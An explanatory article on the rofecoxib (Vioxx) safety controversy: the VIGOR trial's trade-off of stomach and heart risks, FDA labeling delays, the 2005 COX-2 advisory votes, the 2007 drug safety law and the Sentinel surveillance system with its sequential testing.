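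VIGOR had measured both the benefit and the harm. The stomach figures in this table are for complicated events (a bleed, a perforation or a blockage). They come from a BMJ news report, *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*.

| Events per 1,000 person-years in VIGOR | Rofecoxib 50 mg | Naproxen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated stomach events | 6 | 14 | 8 fewer |
| Heart attacks | 7.4 | 1.5 | 5.9 more |
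| All thrombotic events, including heart attacks | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 more |

Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher who studied stomach bleeding, told the Senate Finance Committee that a 500% increase in heart attacks was a poor exchange for a 50% reduction in bleeds. His percentages exaggerate the imbalance because stomach complications were far more common than heart attacks among naproxen users. In absolute numbers, there was about one extra heart attack for each bleed prevented.

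The numbers of deaths avoided and caused were also fairly close, and the difference would not have been clear in 2001. Singh and his colleagues had estimated that stomach bleeding sent 103,000 Americans to hospital each year and killed 16,500, or about 16%. If 16% of stomach complications are fatal, and 27% of heart attacks, as in the Kaiser study, 1,000 people taking rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would have 1.3 fewer deaths from stomach complications and 1.6 more from heart attacks.

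VIGOR had excluded the patients most likely to have heart attacks. Psaty told the senators that in one study 42% of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. He said that in patients like these, the drug might cause more heart attacks than it prevented stomach events. Group Health Cooperative, the health plan where he did much of his research, decided not to put rofecoxib on its list of approved drugs.

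Patients in the trial had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Merck claimed that naproxen protected the heart, but a patient choosing between the two drugs faced a higher risk on rofecoxib whether or not that was true. Shari Targum, the FDA cardiologist who reviewed the trial, concluded that on heart safety naproxen "would be the preferred drug". Merck's explanation mattered more to a patient whose alternative was ibuprofen or no drug at all. A week before the meeting, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote privately to the chief executive that it was impossible to prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. At the meeting, a Merck scientist nevertheless told the advisers that rofecoxib's heart risk was similar to that of placebo.

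The advisers agreed that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than the older drugs. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, said that heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths had unequivocally increased, but he thought naproxen explained at least part of the gap. He supported this with figures on aspirin, which the acting chairman warned were weaker than the other evidence. Nissen also urged caution in changing the label, so as not to overstate the risk. David Wofsy, a rheumatologist, objected that heart attacks had not been the trial's main outcome. The committee recommended that the label describe both the heart findings and the stomach benefit, and no member proposed withdrawal.

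Accounts differ on whether the committee also asked for more research. Kweder wrote that it recommended collecting more information about the heart risk. Berman found no such recommendation in the transcript, only Wofsy's remark that "further studies are always warranted". Six months after the meeting Nissen, with Mukherjee and Topol, published the review that called a trial of heart safety "mandatory".

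### The warning letter and the 2002 label

The FDA could act against misleading promotion without first agreeing the wording with Merck, and it did so in September 2001. Its warning letter, quoted in BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001), accused the company of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR. The agency told Merck to write to doctors and correct the record, and to respond by 1 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Merck to End Vioxx Promotions* (2001). The letter also objected to Merck's promotion of the drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The Justice Department later said Merck had done this for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use.

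The FDA accused Merck of playing down a risk that the official label did not mention until seven months later. The new label came on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the trial results. At the 2001 rate of use, Americans would have filled about 46 million prescriptions for rofecoxib in those 22 months.

The label reported that heart attacks and other cardiovascular events were more common with rofecoxib than with naproxen. It also included early results from a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease, which showed no increase in risk. It advised against long-term use of 50 mg. The FDA also approved rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis, at 25 mg a day.

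Critics objected to where the label put the heart findings and to which results it included. Singh testified that the FDA's cardiology reviewer had wanted the findings under "Warnings", but they went under "Precautions", a less prominent heading. The label left out studies 085 and 090. It cited the Alzheimer's trial for its reassuring heart results but did not mention that almost twice as many patients had died on rofecoxib as on placebo. Psaty compared this with how the FDA handled hormone therapy for women, which received a boxed warning after a large trial found heart risks. That trial had a placebo group, so no company could attribute its result to a protective comparator. This explains some of the difference, but not why the rofecoxib findings went under "Precautions" instead of "Warnings".

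A boxed warning would have affected sales as well as prescribing decisions. Graham believed it would have barred Merck from advertising to consumers, and Grassley said the company had spent $160 million on such advertising. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Now Reviewing Panel's Nod to COX-2s*, the FDA could not ban consumer advertising, but a boxed warning made it difficult because advertisements had to disclose the drug's harms.

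Graham also told the senators that the 2002 label had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He gave no figures, and the IMS count of high-dose prescriptions covers the drug's whole time on the market and does not separate out those written after April 2002. Total prescriptions were about a quarter lower in 2004 than in 2001. If the high-dose share stayed the same, high-dose prescriptions also fell by about a quarter, but other drugs and bad publicity could explain the drop as well as the label could.

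In August 2004, FDA staff disagreed about the high dose when Graham wanted to present the Kaiser results with the conclusion that nobody should take it. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change the conclusion, because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Kweder said that reviewers questioned the word "never" because the label already limited the high dose to five days, and that Graham revised his text voluntarily. Graham said he changed it because he feared the data would otherwise never appear. That month the FDA also approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

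### Merck's decision to withdraw

Merck learned of the APPROVe results on 23 September 2004 and announced the withdrawal a week later. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told CNN (2004) that the company had now confirmed a risk compared with placebo for the first time.

Merck said it could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label. It chose to withdraw the drug because of "the availability of alternative therapies, and the questions raised by the data", according to its statement reproduced in PBS NewsHour's *Merck Pulls Pain Medication Vioxx From Market* (2004). Merck's market value fell by about $26 billion.

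Merck judged rofecoxib against the alternatives. A doubled risk of heart attack might be acceptable in the only drug that could treat a disabling disease, but rofecoxib relieved pain no better than many other drugs. The alternatives were much the same in 2001, so the same argument applied then, although the evidence was weaker. A company also has to consider lawsuits, so its decision to stop selling a drug does not by itself prove that a regulator should have ordered the withdrawal.

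Kweder credited the withdrawal to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". This overstates the agency's role. After the 2002 label change, the FDA required Merck to submit heart data from its continuing trials and made sure that those trials monitored heart risk carefully. But Merck had set up APPROVe to find a new use for the drug. Graham, who was leading the FDA's own study of the risk, testified that he did not know the trial existed until Merck announced its results.

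### The votes of February 2005

Celecoxib and valdecoxib stayed on sale after the withdrawal, and new trials soon linked both to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA convened two advisory committees for three days in February 2005. All 32 voting members agreed that the three COX-2 inhibitors raised cardiovascular risk, but for each drug a majority judged that the balance of risk and benefit supported marketing it.

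The majority that voted for rofecoxib's return wanted new restrictions on it. The Hospitalist reports that the panel recommended dropping the 50 mg dose, allowing only 12.5 mg and limiting treatment to short periods. For valdecoxib, the panel wanted to rule out use in heart surgery patients, and several members opposed use beyond six months. Rheumatologists' votes decided both results in the drugs' favour. Alastair Wood, the chairman, voted against both drugs, saying the trials had produced a far larger safety signal than the FDA had seen with any drug it had withdrawn for safety reasons.

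A week later, The New York Times reported that ten of the members had recently consulted for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was developing a COX-2 inhibitor. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* gives the breakdown for rofecoxib and valdecoxib. The figures for celecoxib can be calculated from the consumer group Public Citizen's finding that members with ties cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, and the others 56%.

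| Drug | Votes for and against marketing | Ten members with industry ties | The other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Rofecoxib | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |
| Valdecoxib | 17–13, 2 abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, 2 abstentions |

Without the votes of the ten members with industry ties, the panel would have rejected both rofecoxib and valdecoxib. If industry ties had no connection with votes, these members would have backed rofecoxib this heavily by chance only about one time in 170.

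That does not show that money changed the votes. Rheumatologists treated the patients who valued these drugs, and drug companies would naturally seek them out as consultants, so specialty could explain both the ties and the votes. An adviser paid only by Pfizer also had no obvious financial reason to bring back a competitor's drug. But the FDA could have avoided the question by recruiting a different panel. According to the NZ Herald, the agency replied that it had screened members under its usual strict ethics rules. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the agency had long argued that it has to balance expertise against possible conflicts of interest.

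Berman applies the newspaper's finding to the 2001 advisory committee, but the finding concerned the 2005 panel. In 2001 the FDA disclosed that seven of the ten outside experts had interests that could create a conflict, but it mostly did not say what those interests were.

### The memorandum of 6 April 2005

The panel's advice did not bind the FDA, whose officials reviewed the evidence again. Jenkins and Seligman set out their reasoning in the April memorandum. They agreed with the panel that celecoxib, rofecoxib and valdecoxib were all riskier than placebo, but declined to rank the three drugs by risk.

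Trial results for celecoxib conflicted, although Wood had said that the votes amounted to a "clear ranking" with celecoxib the safest. In one polyp-prevention trial, patients taking 400 mg a day had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, and those taking 800 mg had 3.4 times the risk. A nearly identical trial found only 1.1 times the risk at 400 mg a day. Patients took the drug twice a day in the first trial and once a day in the second, but nobody knew whether this explained the different results.

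The trial of lumiracoxib showed how unstable such figures could be. One sub-study compared the drug with naproxen and the other with ibuprofen. Lumiracoxib users had 1.1 events per 100 person-years in the first and 0.58 in the second, though the dose was the same. The rates for naproxen and ibuprofen were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.74. Lumiracoxib therefore looked worse than naproxen and better than ibuprofen, but neither difference was statistically significant.

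Advisers who ranked celecoxib as safest relied partly on dose. Nissen pointed out that most patients took 200 mg a day, a dose at which he saw no sign of added risk. Patient records also favoured celecoxib, but Jenkins and Seligman trusted records less than trials when the differences were small. They made a partial exception for 50 mg of rofecoxib, which had looked dangerous in both records and trials.

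Regulators next compared the COX-2 inhibitors with the older NSAIDs. Celecoxib had shown no more heart risk than ibuprofen or diclofenac in a trial of about 8,000 patients, and etoricoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, had shown about the same heart risk as diclofenac in a trial of about 7,100. If COX-2 inhibitors are riskier than placebo, older drugs with about the same risk are probably riskier than placebo too. There were hardly any long placebo-controlled trials of the older drugs to test this directly.

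Jenkins and Seligman extended the conclusion to the whole class, writing that it was reasonable to assume every NSAID increased the risk until better trials showed otherwise. They exempted aspirin because large trials had shown that it prevents heart attacks in some patients. They included naproxen, despite its favorable results in VIGOR, because preliminary data from an Alzheimer's prevention trial had shown more events on naproxen than on celecoxib or placebo.

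The memorandum reversed the burden of proof that Graham had complained about five months earlier. It treated more than 20 older drugs, most of which had never been through a long trial, as harmful until proven safe. This stricter presumption was easier to adopt because it led to a warning, and the FDA did not propose removing the drugs on the same evidence.

The memorandum recommended a boxed warning about heart risk and stomach bleeding for all prescription NSAIDs, and a leaflet for patients. It also advised against using any of them except aspirin immediately after coronary bypass surgery. Jenkins and Seligman wanted to stop doctors from assuming that switching from a COX-2 inhibitor to an older drug would remove the danger. But one warning for every drug makes a safer choice harder to see. Several members of the February panel had objected to a common warning for that reason, because naproxen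 seemed to do better than the others, and the pooled trial data of 2013 supported them.

### Why valdecoxib went and celecoxib stayed

The FDA assumed that every NSAID carried some heart risk but could not say which carried more, so it could not use that risk to justify removing one drug and keeping another. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that valdecoxib's heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, because no data showed that the risk was greater than with other NSAIDs. They looked instead for a benefit or harm that distinguished one drug from the others.

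| Drug | Benefit that set it apart | Harm that set it apart | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | Fewer ulcers seen on endoscopy | None | Keep, with a boxed warning and a new long-term study |
| Valdecoxib | Fewer ulcers seen on endoscopy | Severe skin reactions, with seven reported deaths | Withdraw |
| Ketorolac (Toradol) | The only NSAID available by injection for pain | Serious reactions with use beyond five days | Keep, with its existing boxed warning |
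| Rofecoxib | Fewer serious bleeds than naproxen | Possibly more high blood pressure and heart failure | Full review before any return |

Skin reactions were the deciding factor for valdecoxib. Doctors could not predict who would have one, because the reactions occurred after both short and long use, and in people with and without an allergy to sulfa drugs. A warning could do little to prevent them. Ketorolac was also dangerous, but doctors could limit its use to five days, and it helped patients who could not swallow tablets. Valdecoxib had no such role, since its endoscopy results gave it no advantage over celecoxib, and no study showed that it prevented serious bleeding or helped patients whom other drugs had failed.

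Jenkins and Seligman recommended withdrawing valdecoxib, against the panel's 17–13 vote to keep it on the market, though they cited the reasons of those who had voted no. Practising rheumatologists on the panel had argued for keeping the drug with full warnings and letting patients decide. Jenkins and Seligman answered that more than 20 other NSAIDs remained on sale, so patients would lose little. They left open limited access for people who believed valdecoxib was their best option.

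Jenkins and Seligman's case for celecoxib was not very strong. Only rofecoxib had been proved to reduce serious bleeding, and a large trial had found no such advantage for celecoxib. They also favored keeping a wide choice of NSAIDs because they accepted the common belief that patients who get no relief from one may respond to another, though no controlled trial had confirmed it. The FDA was thus prepared to count both a benefit and a harm that were plausible but unproven. It wanted Pfizer to commit to a long trial comparing celecoxib with naproxen and other drugs to settle the question of heart risk, which led to the PRECISION trial.

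Jenkins and Seligman saw no need for action on rofecoxib, since Merck had already withdrawn it. They wanted the FDA's new Drug Safety Oversight Board and another advisory committee to examine any proposal to resume sales. The agency had discussed a possible return with Merck, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*, but the company did not bring the drug back.

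### Why ibuprofen stayed on the shelves

Americans could buy ibuprofen, naproxen and ketoprofen without a prescription. The class warning made this awkward, because these would apparently be the first drugs to remain available over the counter while their prescription forms carried a boxed warning. Jenkins and Seligman defended over-the-counter sale on the grounds that the doses were generally well below the prescription maximum and the packet instructions limited use to 10 to 14 days unless a doctor advised otherwise.

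The FDA kept non-prescription NSAIDs on sale and asked for clearer labels. Most of the trials that had found harm did so only after months or years of treatment. The exception was valdecoxib after bypass surgery, and a short trial of it in other kinds of surgery had found no increase. The short trials that supported the approval of the non-prescription NSAIDs had shown no sign of heart risk. Other non-prescription painkillers can also cause life-threatening harm, so removing the NSAIDs would have exposed people to different dangers.

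The short trials were the weakest part of this argument. Like rofecoxib's approval trials, they could not detect a small increase in heart attacks, and Jenkins and Seligman claimed only that they gave "some reassurance". Suppose that 50 million people each took ibuprofen for ten days a year, that their background rate was 5 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years and that the drug raised this rate by 10%. It would then cause about 700 heart attacks a year, which no trial of short-term use would reveal. The same people would get 500 million days of pain relief, and many would otherwise have taken something else. Keeping the drugs on sale may well be right on those figures, but the memorandum contains no such calculation.

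### Where the number of users counted

Jenkins and Seligman wrote of "an urgent public health need" to decide, because the harms were serious and a very large number of patients took these drugs. Mass exposure was therefore a reason to act quickly on incomplete evidence, and it also supported the decision to warn everyone who took an NSAID.

The number of people exposed did not affect the FDA's decision about which drugs should stay on the market. Its memorandum has no estimate of excess cases or count of person-years, although Graham and his colleagues had published a national estimate of excess cases two months before. The FDA removed valdecoxib and kept celecoxib, which had far more users.

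A benefit-risk judgement can leave out the number of users because total benefit and total harm both grow in proportion to it. If a drug gives the average user a benefit b and a harm h, measured on the same scale, its net effect on N users is N × (b − h). A drug that is worth taking for one patient is therefore still worth taking when ten million similar patients use it.

The formula assumes that b and h are known and stay the same as use spreads. Neither was true of rofecoxib. The heart risk was uncertain for years, and each month of delay risked more harm because so many people were taking the drug. The average benefit also fell as use spread beyond patients at risk of ulcers. The uncertainty about heart risk, with so many people exposed, justified the FDA's urgency in 2005 and would have justified it equally in 2001.

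### The case for and against the FDA

Kweder defended the FDA by saying it had followed the evidence as it developed. It took VIGOR to its advisers, put the findings on the label, helped to pay for the Kaiser study and required heart monitoring in the long trials. Studies of patient records had conflicting results, and APPROVe was the first trial to show a clear difference from placebo. Janet Woodcock, another senior official, described NSAIDs in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock* as among the more toxic drugs on sale for chronic conditions. If the FDA had removed rofecoxib in 2001, patients would have switched to drugs whose heart risks nobody had measured.

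Graham called the case "a profound regulatory failure". He testified that in September 2004, eight days before the withdrawal, FDA managers asked him why he had studied rofecoxib at all, since the label change had dealt with the matter. One called his study "a scientific rumor". He blamed the FDA for having the officials who approved a drug also judge complaints about it.

Topol criticized the FDA for not insisting on a proper trial of heart safety. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that he and Richard Horton, editor of the Lancet, faulted the agency for asking only for label changes. Merck had considered a heart safety trial in 2000. According to Berman, who draws on reporting by The New York Times, the company saw no "compelling marketing need" for one and worried that it would send the wrong signal about its confidence in the drug.

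The FDA's limited powers are only a partial excuse. It could not usually order a company to run a new trial of an approved drug, but in 2001 Merck needed the FDA's approval to sell rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis. Berman argues that the FDA could have withheld that approval until it had better data on heart safety. A trial begun in 2001 might not have finished much before APPROVe did, but it could have included the patients at highest risk, and doctors would have known that the FDA considered the question open.

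The 2005 decisions are easier to defend than the delay that preceded them. In trial data pooled in 2013, diclofenac was about as risky as the COX-2 inhibitors, so the FDA was right to warn patients about the older drugs as well, though it was probably too pessimistic about naproxen. During the delay, rofecoxib reached its peak sales while the agency negotiated with Merck over the label, and uncertainty about the size of the risk was no reason to keep quiet about it.

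### Europe and Canada

European regulators also suspended valdecoxib in 2005, but they treated the remaining COX-2 inhibitors differently from the FDA. The FDA warned doctors about heart disease and left the choice to them, except after bypass surgery. According to *Decisions by regulatory agencies*, the European Medicines Agency told doctors not to give the drugs to patients with established heart or blood vessel disease caused by poor blood flow, and strengthened the warnings for people with risk factors.

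Keeping a drug from high-risk patients can prevent a large share of the excess cases. In the study Psaty cited, 42% of rofecoxib users had major cardiovascular disease. If their background rate of heart attacks was three times that of the other users, and the drug raised everyone's risk by the same proportion, they would have suffered 68% of the extra heart attacks. Restricting the drug to the other 58% of users would have prevented those heart attacks.

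That calculation assumes that the excluded patients take something safer, but they gain nothing if they switch to diclofenac. For this reason, the FDA treated all NSAIDs as one class, while the European restriction singled out the COX-2 inhibitors. A better policy would have kept patients with heart disease off all the riskier NSAIDs, whichever enzyme they blocked, but in 2005 regulators did not have enough evidence to say which drugs those were.

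Health Canada convened an expert panel in 2005 that also favoured allowing rofecoxib back on the market. Since this separate group reached the same judgement, the American panel's industry ties do not fully explain its vote.

### What patients lost

Patients who stopped taking rofecoxib lost a once-a-day painkiller and, depending on what they took instead, some protection for the stomach. In the 2013 analysis, diclofenac carried about the same risk of serious stomach complications as the COX-2 inhibitors, while naproxen and ibuprofen carried more than twice that risk. Switching to naproxen therefore lowered the risk of heart attack but raised the risk of stomach complications. Switching to full-dose ibuprofen may have raised the stomach risk with no clear benefit to the heart.

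Patients could reduce that loss by adding a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that suppresses stomach acid. Wood suggested this for naproxen users at the 2005 meeting. Singh told senators that several studies had found such combinations of older drugs as effective as rofecoxib and almost as safe for the stomach, but Jenkins and Seligman wrote that data comparing the strategies were lacking. If Singh was right, rofecoxib's main advantage was small compared with these combinations, even before accounting for heart attacks.

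Pain relief is harder to measure because trials found the drugs equally effective on average. The economist Craig Garthwaite studied it indirectly, treating the sudden withdrawal as a natural experiment, and found that fewer older people continued to work afterwards. This is evidence of a loss of function, which a count of bleeds and heart attacks leaves out. But it does not show that rofecoxib was a better painkiller than its alternatives, because the withdrawal also frightened people away from similar drugs, and some may have gone without effective treatment altogether.

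News of a trial linking celecoxib to heart risk cut the drug's sales by almost half in two months, without any order from the FDA. In the week of December 2004 when the risk became public, celecoxib had 44% of retail sales of prescription painkillers, worth $44 million. By the week ending 11 February 2005, before the advisers had met, its share was 23% and its sales were $24 million, according to CBS News.

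### The 2015 warnings and the attempt to revive rofecoxib

In February 2014 the FDA asked its advisers whether the pooled trials showed that naproxen was safer for the heart than other NSAIDs. A majority thought the evidence was not strong enough. In July 2015 the agency strengthened the warnings on all NSAIDs except aspirin, including those sold without a prescription, but still declined to rank the drugs. It now told patients that the risk of heart attack or stroke could rise within the first weeks of use, and that longer use and higher doses might raise it further. It extended the warning to people without heart disease, while noting that people with heart disease faced the greatest risk.

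In 2005, Jenkins and Seligman considered non-prescription NSAIDs safe partly because harm usually seemed to appear only after months or years of use. The FDA's 2015 statement that harm could begin in the first weeks weakened that reasoning. The agency left the drugs on sale, but it could rely much less on short use to justify this and had to rely more on the low dose.

Rofecoxib attracted new interest as a treatment for arthritis caused by haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which blood does not clot properly. Repeated bleeding into the joints makes them painful and arthritic. Most NSAIDs impair platelets and so worsen the bleeding, but rofecoxib does not. In 2017 an American company, Tremeau Pharmaceuticals, announced plans to develop the drug for these patients. They have few safe alternatives, so a heart risk that was hard to justify in ordinary arthritis might be acceptable to them.

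## What changed in drug safety law and monitoring

The FDA announced its first reforms, a five-step plan, on 5 November 2004, five weeks after Merck withdrew rofecoxib. Kweder described the plan to senators two weeks later. It dealt mostly with how the FDA's own staff worked and gave the agency no new powers, which only Congress could grant.

A scientist who disagreed with a decision could now take the dispute to a panel of FDA staff and outside experts who had not been involved. The panel would have 30 days to recommend to the head of the drug centre what to do. The FDA would look for someone to fill the vacant post of director of the Office of Drug Safety. It would consult outside advisers more often about emerging risks, including whether a harm was limited to one drug or shared by its whole class. It also promised companies final guidance on assessing risks before and after approval,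 and agreed to sponsor an Institute of Medicine study of the whole drug safety system.

The dispute panel was clearly meant for cases like Graham's. But it could only advise the head of the drug centre, who ran both the office that approved drugs and the office that monitored them.

On 15 February 2005, the day before the FDA's advisers met to discuss the COX-2 inhibitors, the health secretary, Mike Leavitt, and the acting FDA commissioner, Lester Crawford, announced a second set of changes, including a Drug Safety Oversight Board. According to ScienceBlog's *FDA Improvements in Drug Safety Monitoring*, the board would oversee how the agency managed safety problems, and the FDA would give doctors and patients emerging information about risks and benefits. The board's members were government employees, most of them from the FDA, though Leavitt and Crawford called it independent.

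Earlier warnings would have helped in the rofecoxib case, since the public could have heard about VIGOR while the FDA and Merck were still negotiating over the label. But the FDA could already issue public advisories without a company's consent, and it did not issue one to warn about rofecoxib in 2000 or 2001.

### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The Institute of Medicine's committee published its report in September 2006, with 25 recommendations. Its members included Bruce Psaty, who had testified against the FDA's handling of rofecoxib, and the chairman of the British drug regulator. The committee found that the FDA had too little money for safety work, unclear powers to enforce its decisions and a drug centre whose culture was "not optimally functional". It also criticised both the FDA and the drug industry for failing to tell the public promptly about safety concerns.

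The committee did not think that every withdrawal meant somebody had made a mistake. Trials before approval are too short and too selective to reveal everything about a drug, so it wanted the FDA to keep reassessing each drug for as long as it was on sale. Congress adopted some of its proposals in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007:

| Problem in the rofecoxib case or at the FDA | What the committee recommended | What Congress did in 2007 |
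|---|---|---|
| The FDA bargained with Merck over the label for more than a year | Power to make sales conditional on label changes | Adopted, with deadlines |
| Nobody ran a trial designed to measure heart risk | Power to make sales conditional on new studies | Adopted, with limits |
| The Office of Drug Safety could only advise | Joint authority over safety decisions after approval | Required the FDA to consult both offices about risk strategies |
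| Merck advertised a new drug heavily to consumers | A symbol on new drugs, normally for two years, with limits on consumer advertising meanwhile | Let the FDA consider a symbol in a report |
| Merck left some trials unpublished | Compulsory registration of trials and their results | Adopted, with fines |
| The FDA spent little on safety | More money, preferably from general taxation | Authorised more money from taxes and company fees |
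| The FDA's leadership changed too often | A six-year term for the commissioner | Not adopted |

Congress mostly strengthened the FDA's powers and left the division of authority within the agency unchanged. Under the Act, officials senior enough to approve a drug, such as division directors, decide whether to order a study or a label change. The safety office gained a right to be heard on some questions, but the people who had approved a drug could still decide what to do about its harms.

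The proposed limits on advertising would have lasted two years from rofecoxib's approval, until May 2001. Slower sales would have meant fewer people taking the drug while its heart risk was uncertain, even if nobody had discovered the risk any sooner. Slower sales would also have delayed the benefit to patients at high risk of bleeding, although doctors could still have prescribed the drug to them.

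Before Congress acted, the FDA responded with its own changes. The Los Angeles Times' *Changes will ensure drug safety, FDA says* (2007) reported that the agency would try out reviews of new drugs 18 months after approval, starting with a small number of medicines, and publish the results. Consumer groups called the response too little, too late, while Psaty called it "thoughtful and engaged". An 18-month review of rofecoxib would have fallen in November 2000, the month the VIGOR results appeared in print.

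### The power to order studies

The 2007 Act (U.S. Congress, *110th Congress Public Law 85*) allows the FDA to require a company to study a drug after approval to assess a known serious risk or a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest there may be one. If the drug is already on sale, the agency needs new safety information to require a study, which may come from a trial, side-effect reports, patient records or published research. The agency can also rely on evidence about related drugs. A company that breaks the requirement without good cause may no longer sell the drug.

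The FDA can order a study of patients only if side-effect reports and its own surveillance system would not be enough to answer a safety question. It can order a clinical trial, in which researchers assign the treatment, only if such a study would not be enough either.

VIGOR would have met these conditions. It was a trial, it gave new information about heart attacks, and side-effect reports could not show whether rofecoxib or naproxen explained the difference. Kweder's argument that patient records could not properly account for smoking and other causes of heart disease would have justified ordering a trial.

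Such a trial need not have been unusually large. The lumiracoxib trial followed 18,000 patients for a year. Assuming 10 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years among placebo patients, a trial of the same size and length would almost certainly have detected a doubling of risk. It would also have had about a 70% chance of detecting a 40% increase, close to what the pooled placebo-controlled trials later showed. If the trial had been ordered in early 2001 and had taken a year to recruit patients, its results could have arrived in 2003, a year or so before those of APPROVe. Unlike in APPROVe, heart attacks would have been the main outcome.

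This assumes that Merck kept to the timetable. The Act requires a company to submit a timetable and report its progress, but sets no general time limit for completing a study, and the FDA decides what counts as a good excuse for delay.

### The power to change a label

Congress gave the FDA a much tighter procedure for labels. The agency must notify the company promptly once it believes that new safety information belongs there. The steps are:

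1. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is necessary.
2. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides have up to 30 days to reach an agreement, unless the agency extends the discussions.
3. The FDA then has 15 days in which it may order the change it considers appropriate.
4. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

Without an extension or an appeal, the deadlines add up to 90 days, though the FDA can shorten them if public health requires it. The procedure covers boxed warnings as well as less prominent sections, so a company can no longer keep a finding out of the "Warnings" section just by prolonging negotiations.

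If the FDA had started the process on 8 February 2001, when its advisers recommended a label change, the deadlines would have ended on 9 May. The label actually changed 11 months after that. At the 2001 rate, Americans filled about 23 million rofecoxib prescriptions in the meantime.

But the 90 days begin only once the FDA has decided that the label should change, and the Act sets no deadline for that decision. The agency had held the VIGOR results for nearly eight months before the advisory meeting. A faster label change might also have made little difference if Graham was right that the 2002 label did not affect prescribing of the high dose.

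### Risk strategies and public trial results

The Act allows the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) when it judges that a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. A strategy may be as simple as a leaflet for patients, or it may restrict the drug to trained doctors, certain pharmacies or patients who have had particular tests. If new safety information emerges after approval, the company normally has 120 days to propose a strategy.

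Congress listed six factors that the FDA must consider when deciding on a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy at approval. The list begins with the size of the population likely to use the drug and also includes the background rate of the suspected harm, both of which were central to the rofecoxib case.

The FDA could have used a REMS to enforce the five-day limit on the 50 mg dose, for instance by making pharmacies refuse long repeat prescriptions. The high dose accounted for nearly half of the excess heart attacks in the reconstruction of Graham's estimate, so enforcing the limit could have prevented many of them. Such a scheme would have been much harder to run for the standard dose, which involved millions of patients and tens of thousands of pharmacies.

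The Act also requires companies to register most trials and post their results. A public registry would have made it easier for outsiders to combine data from Merck's placebo-controlled trials before lawsuits made the data public. Violations can cost a company up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if it does not correct them within 30 days of notice.

The registry records changes to a trial's main and secondary outcomes, so a company cannot quietly replace one with another. This might not have prevented the argument over VIGOR's three missing heart attacks, which was about the date Merck stopped counting heart attacks.

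Even under the Act, rofecoxib would have been hard to remove against Merck's wishes. The Act lets the FDA stop sales when a company disobeys an order about studies, labels or risk strategies, but a company that obeys every order can keep selling a dangerous drug until the agency withdraws the drug's approval.

### How Sentinel works

Congress also wanted the FDA to look for harms without waiting for reports. The Act required the agency to develop methods for analysing health records covering at least 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The records were to come from private insurers and from public programmes such as Medicare, which covers older people, and the veterans' health service. The FDA began building the system, called Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it held data on 178 million health plan members, according to Patadia and colleagues.

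There is no central warehouse of patients' records. Each insurer or health system keeps its own data, and the FDA sends questions to them:

1. Every participating organisation converts a copy of its records into the same format. A prescription, a hospital admission or a date of birth then appears in the same place and under the same code in each database.
2. The FDA defines a question precisely. For rofecoxib, it might compare new users of that drug with new users of naproxen, leave out anyone who has had a heart attack in the past year, and count hospital admissions for heart attack while patients are taking either drug.
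3. A coordinating centre turns the question into a computer program and distributes it.
4. Each organisation runs the program on its own data and checks the results.
5. The organisations return totals, such as heart attacks and person-years by drug, age and sex, and the centre combines them.

This protects privacy and keeps the data with people who know its quirks. The shared format saves a lot of time because researchers don't have to write a new program for every database.

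A system covering a hundred million people would have collected enough data to nearly eliminate chance as an obstacle to detecting rofecoxib's risk. That was about a third of the American population in 2001, when rofecoxib use came to roughly 1.7 million person-years. If the people covered had used the drug at the same rate as the rest of the country, the system would have recorded about 600,000 person-years of use that year. At a background rate of 10 per 1,000, detecting a relative risk of 1.3 would have required about 27,000 person-years on rofecoxib, which the system would have recorded in a little over two weeks.

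### Correcting for repeated looks

Analysts who monitor a new drug want to repeat the comparison every few months as records accumulate. Each repeat is another chance for random variation to produce a false alarm. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a harmless drug has about a 14% chance of triggering at least one false alarm over five equally spaced comparisons, and about a 25% chance over 20.

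A method called the maximised sequential probability ratio test keeps the overall chance at 5%. In its simplest form, it compares the number of heart attacks observed among users, O, with the number expected at the background rate, E. Whenever O is larger than E, analysts calculate

score = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. They choose the threshold so that a harmless drug would have only a 5% chance of crossing it at any time during the whole period of monitoring. If monitoring may continue until about 100 heart attacks are expected, the threshold is about 4.

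If a drug has a relative risk of 1.3, about 43 heart attacks will have occurred by the time 33 were expected. The score will then be about 1.35, which would just be significant in a single test for an increase. Correcting for repeated looks raises the threshold to 4, which takes about 127 heart attacks to reach, when about 97 were expected. Continual monitoring therefore needs roughly three times as much data. For a drug that doubles the risk, the score would reach the threshold at about 21 heart attacks, when 10 were expected.

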